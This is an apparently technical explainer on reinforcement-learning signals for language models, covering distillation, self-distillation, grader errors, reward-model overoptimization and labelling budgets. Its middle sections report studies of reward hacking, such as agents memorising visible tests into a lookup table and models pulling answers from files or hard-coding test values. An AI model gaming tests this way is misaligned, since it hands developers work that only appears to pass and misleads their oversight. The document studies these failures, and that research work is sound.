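A *value function* predicts the final reward from an unfinished rollout:

$$V_t=\mathbb{E}\big[R\mid x,\,y_{\le t}\big]$$

Here y<sub>≤t</sub> is the text up to step t. If the prediction rises after a step, the step probably helped, so training can use the change V<sub>t</sub> − V<sub>t−1</sub> as that step's advantage. Take the rollout for 5 + 2 × 3 that multiplied first but ended in 13:

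| Text so far | Predicted chance of success | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 25% | |
| "Multiply first" | 60% | +35 points |
| "2 × 3 = 8" | 2% | −58 points |
| "5 + 8 = 13" | 0% | −2 points |

The changes add up to −25 points, which equals the advantage every token received when the baseline was the mean reward of 1/4. The value function distributes this total unevenly, assigning an increase to the correct decision to multiply first and nearly all of the decrease to the faulty multiplication.

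This adds no new facts about the task, because the value function learned from the rewards of earlier rollouts. By the data-processing inequality, it can't contain more information about the right answers than those rewards did, apart from what the network had learned in pretraining. That prior knowledge can matter. The reward model that Uesato and colleagues trained to predict final results is a value function. Its predictions matched human step labels better than they matched the final results it was trained on, probably because it could already recognise bad arithmetic before that training.

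A good value function also saves computation, because training can use its predictions without waiting for a long rollout to end. If those predictions are wrong, though, training rewards the wrong steps. GRPO avoids this bias by using the group's mean reward as its baseline, which also doesn't require training a second network.

### A teacher that grades every token

In *on-policy distillation*, the student model writes a rollout and a stronger teacher computes the probability it would have given to each of the student's tokens. The gap at token y<sub>t</sub> is

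$$d_t=\log_2\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{T}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where π<sub>θ</sub> is the student and π<sub>T</sub> the teacher. The token's advantage is −d<sub>t</sub>, so training discourages tokens that the teacher finds less likely than the student does. Averaged over the student's possible tokens, d<sub>t</sub> is the KL divergence from teacher to student at that position.

Suppose the student writes "Add first: 5 + 2 = 7, and 7 × 3 = 21." Three of its tokens might score as follows:

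| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | d<sub>t</sub> | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Add" | 1/2 | 1/32 | 4 bits | −4 |
| "7" (after "5 + 2 =") | 1/2 | almost 1 | −1 bit | +1 |
| "21" | almost 1 | almost 1 | 0 | 0 |

The teacher doesn't penalise the wrong answer, because anyone who had already written "7 × 3 =" would continue with 21. It penalises "Add", where the solution went wrong. Thinking Machines show the same pattern in a real rollout about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the teacher penalised the phrases that led to the wrong final answer but not the answer itself.

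If the student gives "Add" and "Multiply" a probability of 1/2 each, and the teacher gives them 1/32 and 31/32, the divergence at that position is ½ × 4 + ½ × (−0.95), or about 1.5 bits. The teacher only has to process the rollout once, and the rollout can be incomplete, whereas DAgger's expert has to write a correction.

### Does it save a factor of 50 to 100?

The figure comes from the 2025 post by Thinking Machines, who trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems for 70 steps. They then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model, which reached the teacher's level in under 10 steps. That reduces the number of steps by a factor of 7 to 10. The rest of the claimed reduction in compute comes from using less compute per step, through shorter rollouts and smaller batches.

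The 50- to 100-fold saving doesn't count the cost of training the teacher, which was the very reinforcement learning run that served as the comparison. For a single student, the total would be 101% to 102% of what reinforcement learning alone takes. Suppose distillation takes 1/k as much computation as reinforcement learning, and one teacher serves n students. The saving compared with training each student by reinforcement learning is

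$$\frac{n}{1+n/k}$$

With ten students and k between 50 and 100, the saving is a factor of 8 to 9. It approaches 50 to 100 only when hundreds or thousands of students share a teacher, or when a suitable teacher already exists.

The experiment shows that much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into finding a good strategy. Thinking Machines reach the same conclusion, and compare distillation to teaching a scientific result after somebody has discovered it. The teacher had learned about right answers only from its pretraining and its rewards. The student could learn from it quickly because it didn't have to repeat the teacher's failed attempts.

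Thinking Machines' other headline figure, a 9 to 30 times reduction in computation, compares on-policy distillation with SFT on two million examples. The factor of 9 assumes the examples already exist, while the factor of 30 includes the computation the teacher uses to write them. Both again leave out the teacher's training. The calculations are right, but Thinking Machines extrapolated the SFT result from 400,000 examples instead of running the larger experiment.

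Qwen's developers compared the two methods without relying on extrapolation. Starting from the same kind of fine-tuned model, reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours and reached 67.6% on AIME 2024, while on-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours and reached 74.4%. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Thinking Machines' work as independent confirmation that the method is efficient. A tenfold saving in GPU-hours is therefore fairly well supported for developers who already have the teacher.

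Sometimes the teacher is an earlier version of the model itself, so no separate teacher has to be trained. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat, its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then brought instruction following back up to 83% and raised the document score to 41%.

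The student also inherits the teacher's limits, because its score measures how closely it resembles the teacher rather than whether it solves the problem. In Gernitis's experiment, distillation ended well below training with rewards for right answers. The set-up may have been unfair to distillation, since the teacher's solutions averaged about 3,200 tokens when it had room, and the student was allowed only 1,536.

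*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds that the usual token-by-token estimate is brittle in long rollouts. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues say it is unclear when the signal helps, when it hurts, and which teacher to use.

### Learning from written feedback

A model can also act as its own teacher if it gets to see something the student didn't. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their method Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). It works like this:

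1. The model attempts a problem.
2. The software collects feedback f, such as an error message, a failed test or a successful rollout of the same problem.
3. The same model rereads its original attempt with the feedback placed before it, and computes new probabilities for the next token at each position.
4. Training moves the model's ordinary probabilities, without the feedback, towards the new ones.

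The advantage of a possible next token v at position t is

$$A_t(v)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

In one example, the model wrote a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." Given this feedback, the model assigned a lower probability to the part of its code that extended the range to n and left the probabilities of most other tokens almost unchanged. The feedback didn't contain the corrected code, so the model supplied the correction from what it already knew.

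On 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B improved from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the rollouts. To find out why, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each rollout, so every token in it got the same advantage, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO but did worse than full SDPO. So the feedback helped partly by adding information and partly by showing which tokens to change.

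The student's score also depended on the feedback given to the teacher. After 60 steps, the student scored 39.9% with error output alone, 42.6% with a successful rollout alone and 48.3% with both. Adding the student's own attempt to both lowered the score to 44.5%, because it kept the teacher closer to the original answer.

SDPO can help even when the environment returns only a reward, by using a successful rollout as feedback on the failed ones. GRPO has access to the same rollouts and rewards, so any gain here comes from SDPO using them better. SDPO averaged 70.2% across science questions and tool use, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. In chemistry, Olmo3-7B-Instruct reached 80.0% with SDPO and 57.5% with the better of two GRPO versions, but in biology both models tested did worse with SDPO than with GRPO.

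Error messages are most valuable when every attempt fails, because the learner can still learn from them when the reward provides nothing. On programming problems that the base model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts, SDPO found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

SDPO depends on the model's ability to use feedback, and it did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The teacher also needs to change slowly. Accuracy peaked at 36.1% when the teacher followed the student, and at 50.6% when Hübotter and colleagues kept the teacher near its starting point.

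*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) reports a case where feedback didn't help. On KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for GPUs, SDPO scored 26.3% when the teacher saw execution results and 30.4% when it saw only the problem. Scores varied widely between the three runs, but they were lower with feedback in every one. The task already had a detailed reward for speed, so the written feedback may have added little.

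### When the teacher knows too much

A teacher that has seen the solution may recommend steps that make sense only to someone who has seen it. If its context contains "11", it may give "11" a high probability straight after the question, skipping the multiplication, and the student then learns to guess. *DemoPSD* (2026) calls this *privileged information leakage*, and notes that copying the teacher at every token can also suppress reasoning that the student needs when it can't see the solution.

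Training is especially likely to remove the student's expressions of uncertainty. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO made answers more than three times shorter on average, which they regard as an improvement. In their example, GRPO's answer to a chemistry question ran to 5,549 tokens, contained "Wait" 25 times and was wrong, while SDPO's took 764 tokens and was right. But on a hard problem a model may need to reconsider its reasoning. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) finds that suppressing too many expressions of uncertainty can make reasoning substantially worse, even when every training example is correct. The effect depends on how often the model expressed uncertainty before self-distillation and on how much of the solution the teacher is given.

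*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this research, cites losses of up to 17% of the original score in models that write long reasoning. It concludes that feedback is riskier the more it presupposes the solution. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) describes similar evidence, in which a full solution did more harm than the final answer alone, and the harm grew when models could think for longer. On this account, an error message is safer because it shows what went wrong without revealing the solution. DemoPSD describes another remedy, which uses the self-teacher only to set the size of each token's update.

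### Search as a teacher

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without human games or a stronger teacher. Its network took a position, gave a probability for each of 362 moves (361 points and a pass), and predicted who would win. Before each move, a search used these outputs to run 1,600 simulations of likely continuations. The search visited promising moves more often, and each move's share of the visits became the target for its probability. The outcome of the game became the target for the network's prediction of the winner.

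Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and the search visits them 1,200, 300 and 100 times. The targets are 75%, 18.75% and 6.25%. The divergence of the network from these targets is

$$0.75\log_2\frac{0.75}{0.25}+0.1875\log_2\frac{0.1875}{0.5}+0.0625\log_2\frac{0.0625}{0.25}\approx 0.8\text{ bits}$$

At that rate, 200 moves provide about 160 bits, while the game's result provides at most 1. The network also gets a target for moves that neither player made.

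Most of these bits come from computation. A learner with unlimited time could work out the search's results from the rules and its own network, so it would learn nothing new from them. A real network can't do that in a single pass, but training on those results lets it immediately give an answer that used to take 1,600 simulations. The improved network then makes the next search better.

Uesato and colleagues used a simple version of this idea with a language model. The model wrote 96 candidates for each next step, a process reward model picked the best, and the language model then learned to imitate the resulting solutions.

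DeepSeek tried a tree search closer to AlphaGo's and couldn't get it to improve the model repeatedly. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, text branches far more than a board game does, and limiting how far each branch could extend left the search stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also relied on a value function to judge unfinished text, and that function was hard to train. When the value function's predictions are bad, the search produces bad targets, however many bits those targets contain.

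### Observations that the reward leaves unused

The text a model reads from its tools can carry many more bits than the reward. If a failed program returns a 40-token error message and the model's average surprisal is half a bit per token, the message carries 20 bits. With an outcome reward, however, the message affects the weights only through the actions the model takes after reading it.

One alternative is to train the model to predict the results of its actions. Meta's *Code World Model* (2025) trains a language model on records of running Python programs to teach it how each line changes the variables. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes agents that try actions and learn to predict the resulting states without a reward. The targets require little extra compute once the rollout exists, because the model has already processed the text.

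Many of the bits have little to do with success, though. An error message may include file paths, times and memory addresses that a model can't predict and wouldn't benefit from predicting. A model that learns to write tool results may also start inventing them instead of calling the tool. And a model can predict exactly how its program will fail without knowing how to fix it. SDPO uses the message to determine how the model's earlier choices should change, rather than as a target to predict, but this depends on the model's ability to interpret the message.

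The table compares these methods for a rollout of N tokens in S steps:

| Method | Information per attempt | Where it comes from | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | at most 1 bit | a checker | teaches almost nothing when success is very rare |
| Process reward, first mistake marked | at most log<sub>2</sub>(S + 1) bits | a person or a learned judge | the model learns to please the judge |
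| Value function | no new information about the task | earlier rewards | wrong predictions reward the wrong steps |
| On-policy distillation | grows with N, wherever the teacher disagrees | a trained teacher | the student inherits the teacher's limits |
| Self-distillation | at most the entropy of the feedback | error messages or successful rollouts | the student copies steps that require the feedback |
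| Search | up to 8.5 bits per move in Go | computation with known rules | poor value predictions mislead the search |
| Predicting observations | the surprisal of the observed text | the environment | the model learns irrelevant details |

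## What a narrow signal does to the quality of supervision

The one-bit limit on a right-or-wrong reward assumes a grader that never makes mistakes, but real graders do. Random mistakes slow learning. Consistent mistakes do more harm because they teach the model the wrong thing. Even a correct grade can be ambiguous, because a pass doesn't show how the model got its answer.

### Random mistakes

Suppose a grader returns the wrong verdict with probability e, whatever the attempt looks like. If the model's success rate is p, the grader passes a share q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e of all attempts. Its verdict then carries

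$$I = h(q)-h(e)\ \text{bits}$$

about whether an attempt was right. Here h(q) is the entropy of the verdict, and h(e) is the part of it that comes from the grader's own mistakes.

| Grader's error rate | Bits at a 50% success rate | At 10% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.081 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.025 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.008 |

The column for a 50% success rate shows the most information each grader can convey. A grader that errs 10% of the time loses about half the information at that success rate and more than two-thirds at a success rate of 1%. On problems this hard, wrong attempts outnumber right ones so heavily that 92% of the attempts it passes are wrong.

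Training can still work. A right attempt gets an average verdict of 1 − e and a wrong one gets e, so if R is the true reward, the average verdict is

$$e+(1-2e)\,R$$

The constant e acts like a baseline, so on average the policy gradient points the same way as it would with a perfect grader, but it is 80% as large when e is 10% and half as large when e is 25%. More rollouts average out the noise. Developers can also grade each attempt three times and take the majority verdict. If the errors in the three gradings are independent, this lowers a 10% error rate to 2.8% and a 25% error rate to 16%.

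### Consistent mistakes

If the answer key for 5 + 2 × 3 wrongly lists 21, the checker fails every rollout that ends in 11 and passes every rollout that ends in 21. Grading each rollout a thousand times doesn't fix the error. The reward still carries up to 1 bit, but that bit measures agreement with the wrong key, so the model learns to add before multiplying.

Two graders with the same accuracy can have very different effects. Suppose each judges 90% of a model's attempts correctly. One makes its mistakes at random. The other errs only by passing every long answer, and 10% of the attempts are long and wrong. Training with the second grader makes the model write more long answers, so the grader may wrongly pass more of them. The 90% figure applies to the model's attempts before training and is a poor guide to the grader's accuracy afterwards.

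Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyse this problem for training that maximises a learned reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal result of such training gives each response y the probability

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where π<sub>0</sub> is the original model, r(y) is the score from the reward model, and a larger β means a stronger penalty. Because the score is in the exponent, a reward model can have a small average error on the original model's responses and still produce a bad new model.

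Suppose 99% of the original model's responses are worth 5 points and 1% are worth nothing. The reward model scores the good ones correctly but gives the worthless ones 10 points. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of a worthless response over a good one by e<sup>5</sup>, or about 148. Worthless responses then make up 60% of the output, and the average true reward falls from 4.95 to 2.0. Doubling β limits their share to 11%, but it also limits what the model can gain from correct scores.

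### A pass can mean several things

A model that answers 11 may have multiplied first, guessed, or found the answer key in a file. The checker correctly returns 1 in every case, so the reward doesn't show which of these happened. This ambiguity makes reward hacking possible even when the checker works as intended.

Training can strengthen a hack quickly if it succeeds more often than honest work. Suppose a model has an exploit that always passes and an honest method that passes 20% of the time, and it uses the exploit in 1% of its attempts. The exploit then accounts for 4.8% of its successes. If the developers repeatedly fine-tune the model to reproduce its own successes, each round multiplies the odds of the exploit by 1/0.2 = 5. Its share goes from 1% to 4.8%, 20% and then 56%. If the honest method passes 90% of the time, the same exploit needs 44 rounds to reach half of all attempts. (Both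 calculations assume that the honest method doesn't improve in the meantime.)

On this account, reward hacking should be most common on problems the model can rarely solve honestly. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reports that nearly every coding model tested tried to get hold of answers instead of working them out, mostly on the hardest problems.

### A compiler that only knows the tests

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The developer supplies 60 short test programs with their expected outputs. The agent can write a real compiler, or store the expected outputs in a table and look them up. Both submissions pass all 60 tests and earn the full reward, and only a program outside the test suite would reveal the difference.

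In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), one agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. The benchmark has 30 programming tasks, ranging from a reader for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. For each task, the agent sees an average of 59 tests of individual features. The researchers hold back about 93 more, which use the same features in combination. In a database task, for example, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test requires one query that does both.

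Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking by subtracting the pass rate on hidden tests from the pass rate on visible ones. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the gaps varied widely. Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under three search strategies. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those whose solution had more than 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length, although length explained only a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, and longer searches didn't reliably close them.

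These figures probably overstate deliberate hacking, because an agent that builds each feature honestly but fails to make them work together also has a gap. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of reward hacking, so it uses a second model to look for solutions that copy values from the visible tests or return fixed answers. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the highest rate of such solutions was 41% of those that passed the visible tests, for a 7-billion-weight Qwen coding model after reinforcement learning.

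The agents in *SpecBench* also didn't change their weights during a task, so the gaps don't show that reinforcement learning taught them to hack. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) offers some evidence on whether reinforcement learning teaches hacking. It gave 13 models tasks that they could do honestly or exploit through shortcuts. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's pretraining but had mostly supervised fine-tuning afterwards, had a rate of 0.6%.

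If we count every task in a chain separately, each model was tested on 180 tasks, so the two DeepSeek rates would correspond to 25 exploits and 1. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two models differ in all their later training, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause. Some models with rates near zero also exploited more on harder versions of the tasks. Simple changes to the test environment, such as removing access to files the model didn't need, cut exploits by 88% without lowering the success rate. Closing off other ways to pass can therefore remove much of the ambiguity about what a pass means.

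### Optimising a learned reward

When no program can check an answer, developers often train a reward model on human comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is trained hard against such a reward model. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they treated the scores from a reward model with 6 billion weights as the true scores. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model against the smaller models.

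The true score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the true score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model (in natural logarithms), and α and β are constants that differ between the two methods. The true score peaks at d = α/2β for best-of-n sampling and at d = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup> for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the formula for the best-of-n score using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Penalizing distance from the original model worked much like stopping early and didn't improve the best true score at a given distance.

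Random error alone would not explain the fall. Suppose the learned score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. On average, the true score then rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in the learned score:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true score})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true score})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real. The fraction is never negative, so more optimisation brings smaller gains than expected but no loss. The labels in the experiment had no random errors, because the response that the large model scored higher was always labelled as the preferred one. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise breaks these assumptions or there is another cause, such as errors that get worse in the kinds of response that training makes more common.

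With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely did better than chance. Going through the same comparisons four times didn't improve the models, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. The same rise and fall occurs when developers train a language model directly on the comparisons. Correcting for response length didn't prevent it and may have made it worse.

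Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In simplified form, with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward is limited to about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min(K,\ \ln M)}$$

where σ is the spread of the true rewards. This is close to the expected size of the highest of M random draws from a bell curve. High values are so rare that each further improvement takes many times more draws. The formula also gives a rule for how far to train, since K should grow in step with ln M. A smaller K wastes some of the comparisons, and a larger one risks exploiting errors in the reward model.

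If the gain is exactly proportional to √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by 40%. Doubling the gain achieved with 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion comparisons. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, judged by a 70-billion-parameter model, growth with √(ln M) fitted the results closely, and it still fitted well when random noise reversed 33.6% of the judgements.

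Collecting more labels slowly reduces the over-optimisation that comes from having too few, but it can't be expected to reduce the kind that comes from consistently mistaken labels. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues could test this, because the judge in their experiments was right by definition. Aouad and colleagues also tested only ways of selecting or reweighting finished samples, and left reinforcement learning to future work.

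### What a fixed budget can buy

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every kind of human feedback as a choice from a set of options. A person making a comparison chooses between two attempts, while a person giving a demonstration chooses among everything she could have done, so her choice can rule out far more possibilities.

The earlier formulas for a hidden right answer let us compare how much information each signal carries. At a success rate of a, a demonstration carries log<sub>2</sub>(1/a) bits and a reliable verdict carries h(a) bits. A comparison of two attempts carries 2a(1 − a) bits, the probability that exactly one is right, if the judge flips a coin when both are right or both are wrong.

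| Model's success rate | Demonstration | Verdict on one attempt | Comparison of two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,024 | 10 bits | 0.011 bits | 0.002 bits |
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 0.081 bits | 0.020 bits |
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.18 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |

When the model's success rate is 1%, a demonstration is the better buy if it costs less than about 80 verdicts or 330 comparisons. If 10% of the verdicts are wrong, the demonstration is worth about 270 of them. When the success rate is 50%, a demonstration is worth only one reliable verdict. Comparisons are worth more than the table suggests when answers vary in quality, because a judge can then have a good reason to prefer one of two acceptable answers.

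Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations. A learner had to work out how much a simulated person cared about each of three features of a map, and could ask for a demonstration of a good route or a comparison of two routes. Demonstrations narrowed the possibilities quickly but soon stopped helping, while comparisons worked more slowly but eventually gave a more precise estimate. A learner that chose the more informative question each time started with demonstrations and moved on to comparisons. It made better decisions than a learner limited to demonstrations and needed fewer questions than one limited to comparisons. However, the simulated people never made mistakes, and the simulations counted both kinds of question equally.

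Step labels fall between a verdict and a demonstration. Marking the first mistake in a ten-step solution provides up to 3.5 bits, but the supervisor has to follow the reasoning instead of just checking the answer.

Supervisors can also trade quantity for care. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on yes-or-no questions about language. It could learn from correct labels, which they priced at $1 each, or from the guesses of a much smaller model at $0.10. (The prices are invented, and real expert labels can cost far more.) The model trained on the cheap labels first and then on the careful ones. These were the best results for each budget, averaged over three data sets:

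| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | all |
| $65 | 70% | all |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | none |

With a small budget, cheap labels were best because the model needed many examples to learn what the task was. At $257, the best plan split the money roughly evenly between cheap labels and more expensive ones. With a large budget, cheap labels were no longer worth their price. Adding two examples to each prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 points at no extra labelling cost.

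In another test, on exam questions, the cheap labels were 70.2% accurate. If their mistakes were random, each label would carry at most 0.12 bits, and ten of them would carry slightly more information than the one careful label that costs the same. A count of bits would therefore favor the cheap labels, yet Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which GPT-4o-mini did better with them. The probable reason is that a weaker language model wrote those labels, and its mistakes follow patterns that a stronger model can learn. Buying more of the labels then teaches those patterns more thoroughly.

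GPT-4o-mini also reached 92% accuracy with only about ten careful labels. Careful judgements may therefore be more practical for capable models than for weak ones, at least on tasks the model already mostly understands. Mallen and Belrose studied only yes-or-no classification, and they caution that results may differ on tasks with long outputs and rare rewards.

### When people can judge but not demonstrate

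The case for demonstrations assumes that somebody can provide good ones, but people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have produced. For example, checking that 12.7 cubed is about 2,048 is much quicker than finding the cube root by hand. When nobody can demonstrate a good answer, a narrow verdict may be the most accurate signal available. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models can also find judging answers easier than producing them, because a rule for judging may be simpler to learn.

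Suppose a supervisor can solve only 30% of a set of problems but judges other people's solutions correctly 95% of the time. If she writes the demonstrations without knowing which are right, 70% of them teach the model a wrong answer. If she instead judges the attempts of a model that succeeds 20% of the time, 83% of the attempts she approves are correct. Training on those attempts can take the model well beyond her ability, even though each verdict carries less than one bit of information.

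The advantage disappears when the model rarely succeeds. At a success rate of 1%, only 16% of the attempts she passes are right, which is worse than her own demonstrations. If spending longer on each judgement reduces her error rate from 5% to 1%, that share rises to half.

Judging can also become harder as outputs get longer. Zhao and colleagues designed *SpecBench* for cases where agents write more code than any developer can review, and developers must rely on automated tests. A person might easily recognise a lookup table in a 50-line program but never find it in one of 50,000 lines.

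## When reinforcement learning is judged necessary

Developers who want a language model to satisfy human preferences can train it directly on people's comparisons, without a reward model. Based on information alone, this should work at least as well as reinforcement learning with a reward model, but in practice it usually works worse. Swamy and colleagues investigated why.

### The information puzzle

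The reward model learns people's preferences from the comparisons, so by the data-processing inequality it can't contain more information about those preferences than the comparisons do. Sampling new text from the language model doesn't add any either, because only the reward model grades the samples.

Under ideal conditions, the two routes even produce the same model. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time. A standard reward model gives each answer a score r and fits the scores so that

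$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

If answer A is preferred to answer B 80% of the time, A's score r is ln 4 higher than B's. Reinforcement learning that maximises the score plus the entropy of the answers then gives each answer a probability proportional to e<sup>r</sup>, so the model writes A four times as often as B. Direct training uses the answers' log-probabilities, ln π(A) and ln π(B), as the scores. It also makes them differ by ln 4, which gives the same four-to-one ratio. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same result in general if the language model and the reward model can represent the same scores and training finds the best fit.

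Their experiments, however, favoured training a reward model first. They trained Pythia language models to summarise posts and used GPT-4o to judge the results. The direct route used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one. For the other route, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned model. They then sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. Only the training pairs differed, yet the second route's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. It also further improved a model that had already been trained directly, with no new human data.

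Swamy and colleagues consider several explanations and find problems with each:

- **The model's own samples are more useful to learn from.** This doesn't say how they help, since the labels come from a reward model trained on the old data. In principle, one could compute the best policy from the reward model without sampling at all.
- **Direct training lets the model drift too far from the original.** Both routes used the same penalty for drifting, and the gap remained.
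- **Extra samples make the search easier, even if they contain nothing new.** Filling in more squares of a sudoku makes it easier to solve even when the existing numbers already determine the answer. But nearly tripling the training data with additional posts barely changed the win rate.
- **Reward models benefit more from varied data.** The second route still helped when all the comparisons came from a single model.
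- **Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar text.** They did, and they were also more accurate on held-out comparisons of the familiar kind. But this only moves the puzzle, because the reward model and the language model had the same starting point and data.

### Judging can be easier to learn than producing

Their own explanation is the *generation-verification gap*, which means that the rule for checking an output can be simpler than the rule for producing one. Checking a route through a maze only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding a route from anywhere requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. If summaries are also simpler to judge than to write, a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that score best under some simple rule, whereas direct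 training has to search among all policies.

This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, which limits what an ideal learner could extract from the comparisons. A real learner extracts less than this limit, and training a reward model first may help it extract more. In his later thesis, Swamy describes this as trading computation for data.

If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than producing. Swamy and colleagues tested this first by cutting the summaries to two words, which makes writing one about as simple as judging one. The reward-model route then gained only about 1 point. They also replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by how many words it shares, in order, with a human-written reference summary. To judge by this score, a model would have to know the reference, and then it could simply write it out. The reward-model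 route gained nothing in this test, although further direct training still raised the score slightly.

In normal summarising, a reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries almost as well as one as large as the language model. This fits the idea that judging a summary is simpler than writing one.

The two-word result could also mean there was little left to improve, and a reward model without access to the reference summaries may just be a bad reward model. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the others. They also expect the gap to vanish with unlimited data, but they couldn't test this, and the gap stayed roughly constant as they varied the number of comparisons.

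The idea also has some theoretical support. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a robotics paper, restates a theorem by Setlur and colleagues about demonstrations from experts who solve problems in different ways. With n examples, the shortfall from imitation shrinks no faster than 1/√n, while the shortfall from learning a verifier shrinks like 1/n. A hundred times the data cuts the first shortfall at most tenfold and the second a hundredfold. Imitation improves more slowly because the model has to reproduce the experts' mixture of styles, whereas a verifier only has to recognise success.

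### Rewards from outside the data

The puzzle doesn't arise when an automated check such as a unit test is run on each new attempt, or when people compare new samples during training, because both can add new information. Suppose developers have pass-or-fail results for 1,000 programs, which provide at most 1,000 bits. A reward model trained on these results can grade a million new programs, but its grades add no information about what the tests require. Running the real tests on another 1,000 programs can add up to 1,000 bits.

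Reinforcement learning may help in two distinct ways. A learned reward can make better use of existing data, while an outside check can supply facts that the data never contained. Swamy and colleagues note that their argument covers a reward model trained on a checker's verdicts, but not the checker itself.

Neither benefit necessarily requires fresh samples after every update. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compares DPO on a fixed set of samples with versions that draw new ones during training. On two tests of open-ended instructions, fully fresh samples raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 56.6% and the ArenaHard score by 45.6%, relative to the fixed set. Refreshing the samples only occasionally worked about as well.

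The benefit may also shrink in larger models. In *Aletheia* (2026), which trains models to judge code, GRPO's advantage over DPO on fixed data fell from 23.27 points with 1.5 billion weights to 6.65 with 14 billion. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) argues that training on a fixed set of graded rollouts is a strong alternative for reasoning models, partly because developers can generate the rollouts once and reuse them to try different settings.

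### When practice is necessary, and when it is enough

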